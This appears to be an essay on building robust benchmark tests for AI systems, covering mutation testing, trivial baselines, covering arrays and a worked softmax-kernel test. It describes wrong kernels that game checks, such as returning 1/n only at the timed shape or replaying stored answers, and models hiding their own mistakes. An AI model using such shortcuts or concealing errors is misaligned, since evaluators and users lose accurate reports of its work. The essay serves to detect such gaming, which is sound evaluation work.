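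Test writers should not see the code of the wrong solutions, or they may write tests that catch only those. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), the tests must reject every wrong solution, or mutant, and pass the reference solution three times in a row. If a mutant gets through, the test writer learns which requirement it violates, what triggers the fault and how the program then misbehaves, but never sees its code. For example, one mutant lets everyone in when an access list contains only address ranges.

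Some surviving mutants are harmless because they behave exactly like the original program. No test can reject these *equivalent* mutants, so testers usually leave them out of the score, but that decision also needs checking. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for chip designs, checked the mutants it had excluded on 12 tasks by running them against the hidden tests, since a mutant that fails any test cannot be equivalent.

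Mutation testing also assumes a *coupling effect*, which *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes as the idea that tests that detect simple faults will probably detect complex ones too. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses an earlier classification of 357 real faults. Of these, 262 (73%) were coupled to mutants, 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and 63 (18%) were not coupled to mutants at all. These were ordinary bugs, and the coupled share could well be lower for shortcuts that exploit a test.

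### Running trivial solutions

Some wrong solutions need no knowledge of the task, so an evaluator can run them on a whole benchmark at almost no cost. Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that returns empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks, in which agents handle customers' requests. It succeeded on 38% of the tasks, while a GPT-4o agent succeeded on 35%.

The empty agent scored on requests that are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and declines, leaving the booking unchanged. The empty agent also leaves it unchanged, and the benchmark counted that as success. Requiring the agent to state its reason for declining would distinguish the two. Reporting possible and impossible requests separately would at least show where the 38% comes from.

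The trivial solutions worth testing depend on what the benchmark asks for. *VerifierBench* (2026) has models write programs that judge other agents' work, so it tested judges that accept everything, reject everything or demand an exact match. For ordinary questions, an evaluator might try the most common answer, a copy of the question, a refusal and a list of every possible answer. A benchmark should give all of these low scores, but that is only a minimum requirement, because most of the wrong kernels described earlier were much less crude.

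### Covering combinations

*Combinatorial testing*, as Gay (2016) defines it in lecture slides, covers every combination of a chosen number of parameters with few tests. The resulting list of tests is a *covering array*. With five axes of four settings each, a full test takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs. Covering every pair of settings takes far fewer, because each run covers ten pairs at once:

| Combinations covered | Fewest runs |
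|---|---|
| Every setting of every axis | 4 |
| Every pair of settings | 16 |
| Every group of three | 64 |
| Every group of four | 256 |
| All five together | 1,024 |

If each axis has four settings, any two axes have 16 pairs of settings, so covering every pair takes at least 16 runs. For five such axes, 16 runs are enough. Other numbers of axes and settings often need a few more runs than the minimum, and software can find a good arrangement.

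Studies at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most of the software failures they examined depended on one or two factors, and none on more than six. This supports testing pairs of axes first, but shortcuts can depend on more factors than ordinary bugs. If rows, columns and sign count as separate axes, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel fails only on a combination of all three. The dropped terms in cuBLAS depended on four conditions.

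One setting can also hide the effect of another in the same run. A NaN in a row of softmax inputs makes the whole output row NaN, and you can't learn anything about the other settings from that run. This is another reason to test error conditions separately, as Ostrand and Balcer do.

### Ranking the axes by effect

If the budget does not cover every axis, the evaluator can measure which ones change the results most. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which models repair 213 broken GPU programs, varying four parts of the evaluation procedure one at a time. Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the models, and is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

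| What changed | Largest change in a model's score | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed for a repair to count | 40.0 points | Not given |
| Amount of feedback after a failure | 14.6 points | 0.73 |
| Five successive revisions or five fresh attempts | 9.9 points | 0.47 |
| Number of earlier attempts shown | 8.5 points | 0.60 |

The 14.6 comes from Li and colleagues' detailed scores for GPT-5.4, although their text gives 12.7. The choice between revisions and fresh attempts changed the models' ranking the most, even though it changed scores far less than the minimum speed did. Li and colleagues used a higher randomness setting for the fresh attempts, so that comparison varied two things at once.

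*Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, separates these effects. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + setting effect + interaction.

The interaction is the part of the score that depends on the particular pairing of model and setting. The variances of the last three terms are the *variance components*. In the seven models' published scores with revisions and with fresh attempts, differences between models account for about 78% of the total variance, the setting accounts for none, and the interaction and random noise together account for the other 22%. Fresh attempts lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average, but they lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's score by 9.9 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 5.6. An evaluator who looked only at the setting's average effect would have dropped the setting that reordered the models most.

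Varying one axis at a time also misses faults that need two changes together, such as the softmax kernel whose error exceeded the tolerance only when rows were long and had a few large entries. A 16-run covering array is better in one respect, because its balance lets the evaluator estimate the average effect of all five axes from the same runs. Those estimates use all the information in the 16 results, so the evaluator needs more runs to separate them from noise or interactions.

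A more serious objection is that any ranking by average effect will overlook rare failures. If lengths from 1 to 1,024 are equally likely, a program that fails only on lists of length 1 has its pass rate lowered by about 0.1 percentage points, so length seems hardly to matter.

The objection holds for checks meant to certify a solution, so the evaluator should not use the ranking to allocate the whole budget. The evaluator should first choose enough tests that every deliberately wrong solution fails at least one. This means keeping any setting that alone exposes some wrong solution, however small its average effect. The evaluator should also keep any setting where a failure would be serious, and can then use the ranking to allocate the remaining tests. This procedure still will not catch a rare failure at a setting that nobody listed.

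### Reporting fixed axes and keeping some tests private

GPT-5.4 repaired 55.5% of the CUDABeaver programs when any working repair counted, but only 15.5% when the repair had to run 1.5 times as fast as the reference. Both figures are hard to interpret unless the report states the required speed. Li and colleagues propose a standard card for reporting such details. Zhu and colleagues found shortcomings in how all ten benchmarks they assessed reported results.

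The same card can list each input axis, the settings tested, and any wider range the specification allows. For KernelBench's ReLU task, such a card would have shown that the shape never changed and no entry was negative.

If the evaluator publishes such a list, solvers can also see which shortcuts would pass. Hiding an axis altogether would be unfair, but the evaluator can keep the tested settings and combinations private until a round of testing ends, then publish the full list and use new settings in the next round.

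Changing which axes are tested from round to round gives weaker protection. Suppose each round tests three axes out of twelve, chosen at random. A shortcut that only one axis can expose passes a round with probability 3/4, and passes ten independent rounds with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. That may be good enough for a leaderboard that runs every month, but not for a single decision to accept a program. Training may still reinforce a shortcut that is rewarded three times out of four. Results from different rounds are also hard to compare unless some of the tests stay the same.

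### A hidden test for a softmax kernel

Suppose a benchmark task is to write a kernel that computes the softmax of each row of a matrix. Under the specification, the matrix has 1 to 64 rows and 1 to 4,096 columns, in any of four number formats and any memory layout that PyTorch accepts. If a row contains a NaN, its whole output row must be NaN. The benchmark times kernels on a matrix of 64 rows and 4,096 columns, and this size is published in advance.

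Each output must be within 2% of a high-precision reference, apart from outputs too small for the number format. The limit is relative so that a kernel returning zeros fails even on long rows.

Five axes with four settings each come straight from the specification. In the plan below, "normal" means random numbers from a standard normal distribution. "Strided" means that the matrix consists of every second column of a larger one, and "offset" that it begins one entry into a larger block of memory. These 16 runs contain every pair of settings:

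| Row length | All entries 0 | Normal | Normal plus 100 | One entry 20, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 row, fp64, plain | 2 rows, fp16, offset | 5 rows, bf16, transposed | 64 rows, fp32, strided |
| 3 | 2 rows, fp32, transposed | 1 row, bf16, strided | 64 rows, fp16, plain | 5 rows, fp64, offset |
| 257 | 5 rows, fp16, strided | 64 rows, fp64, transposed | 1 row, fp32, offset | 2 rows, bf16, plain |
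| 4,096 | 64 rows, bf16, offset | 5 rows, fp32, plain | 2 rows, fp64, strided | 1 row, fp16, transposed |

The evaluator first confirms that a correct kernel passes, which can reveal mistakes in the check itself. Near 100, fp16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding an input can change an output by about 3%. The reference therefore has to use the rounded inputs, or the check will reject correct kernels. Trivial kernels that return zeros or copy their input both fail.

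The evaluator then tries ten wrong kernels, and the plan catches six. The matrix with 64 rows of 257 normal numbers catches four of these by itself. The other four kernels pass all 16 runs:

- One keeps its running total in fp16 when the input is fp16, so it fails on long rows of equal entries. The plan's only long fp16 row has a single large entry, and the other terms are too small to matter.
- One returns 1/n, where n is the row length, but only at the timed shape. The plan tests that shape once, with all entries 0, and 1/n is then the right answer.
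- One stores its first answer for each shape. The plan never uses the same shape twice.
- One replaces NaN with an ordinary number. The plan contains no NaN.

The first two faults each depend on three settings, which covering pairs does not guarantee to catch. Six extra runs catch all four kernels: a long fp16 row of zeros, the timed shape with each of the other three kinds of values, a second call with new values at an old shape, and a matrix with one NaN. The final test has 22 runs:

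| Axis | Settings | Wrong kernel exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Row length | 1, 3, 257, 4,096 | Fills the tail with zeros; normalises each block of 1,024 separately |
| Values | All 0, normal, normal plus 100, one large entry | Always returns 1/n; overflows because it does not subtract the largest entry |
| Number of rows | 1, 2, 5, 64 | Uses the number of rows instead of columns to find where a row starts |
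| Memory layout | Plain, transposed, strided, offset | Assumes the plain layout |
| Number format | fp64, fp32, fp16, bf16, plus a long fp16 row of zeros | Keeps its total in fp16 |
| Values at the timed shape | All four kinds | Returns 1/n only at that shape |
| Repeated calls | New values at an old shape | Returns a stored answer |
| Non-finite entries | None, one NaN | Replaces NaN with a number |

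A run of this kernel takes a fraction of a second, so an evaluator could test all 1,024 combinations as well as the special cases. The small plan is more useful when each run takes an agent an hour. The report should still mention what stayed fixed, which here includes the type of GPU.

### A test of whether a model admits its mistakes

The same steps work for conduct, although the correct behaviour is harder to define. Suppose the specification says that a model should report a mistake in its own work when it has made one, and should not confess to one it hasn't made. Some axes follow from that sentence, and others from the kinds of scenario that change how models behave:

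| Axis | Settings | Wrong behaviour exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a mistake | Yes, no | Apologising every time |
| What the user does | Says nothing, asks if the work is right, insists it is wrong, praises it | Admitting mistakes only under pressure |
| Cost of admitting it | None, the task counts as failed | Hiding costly mistakes |
| Setting | Chat, work with tools | Admitting mistakes only in chat |

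The trivial solution is a script that always replies "You're right, I made a mistake." It passes any test in which every case contains a mistake and the judge checks only for an admission. It fails if some cases contain no mistake, or if the judge also requires the model to say what went wrong. To produce less obvious wrong solutions, the evaluator can instruct a model to behave in each of the ways listed in the last column, then confirm that the test catches each one.

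Eight scenarios are enough to cover every pair of settings, compared with 32 for the full set. The evaluator should add the case where concealment is most likely, when a model working with tools has made a serious mistake and the user says nothing about it. A model's behavior also varies from one conversation to the next. If a model hides its mistake in 5% of conversations in a scenario, the evaluator needs 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Nine scenarios would therefore need 531.

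The evaluator has to know where the mistakes are, and the easiest way is to plant them in a record of the model's earlier work. But a model may be more likely to report an error that it does not recognise as its own. If every mistake is planted, the evaluation does not vary whether the mistakes are the model's own, and the evaluator should report this fixed axis with the results.
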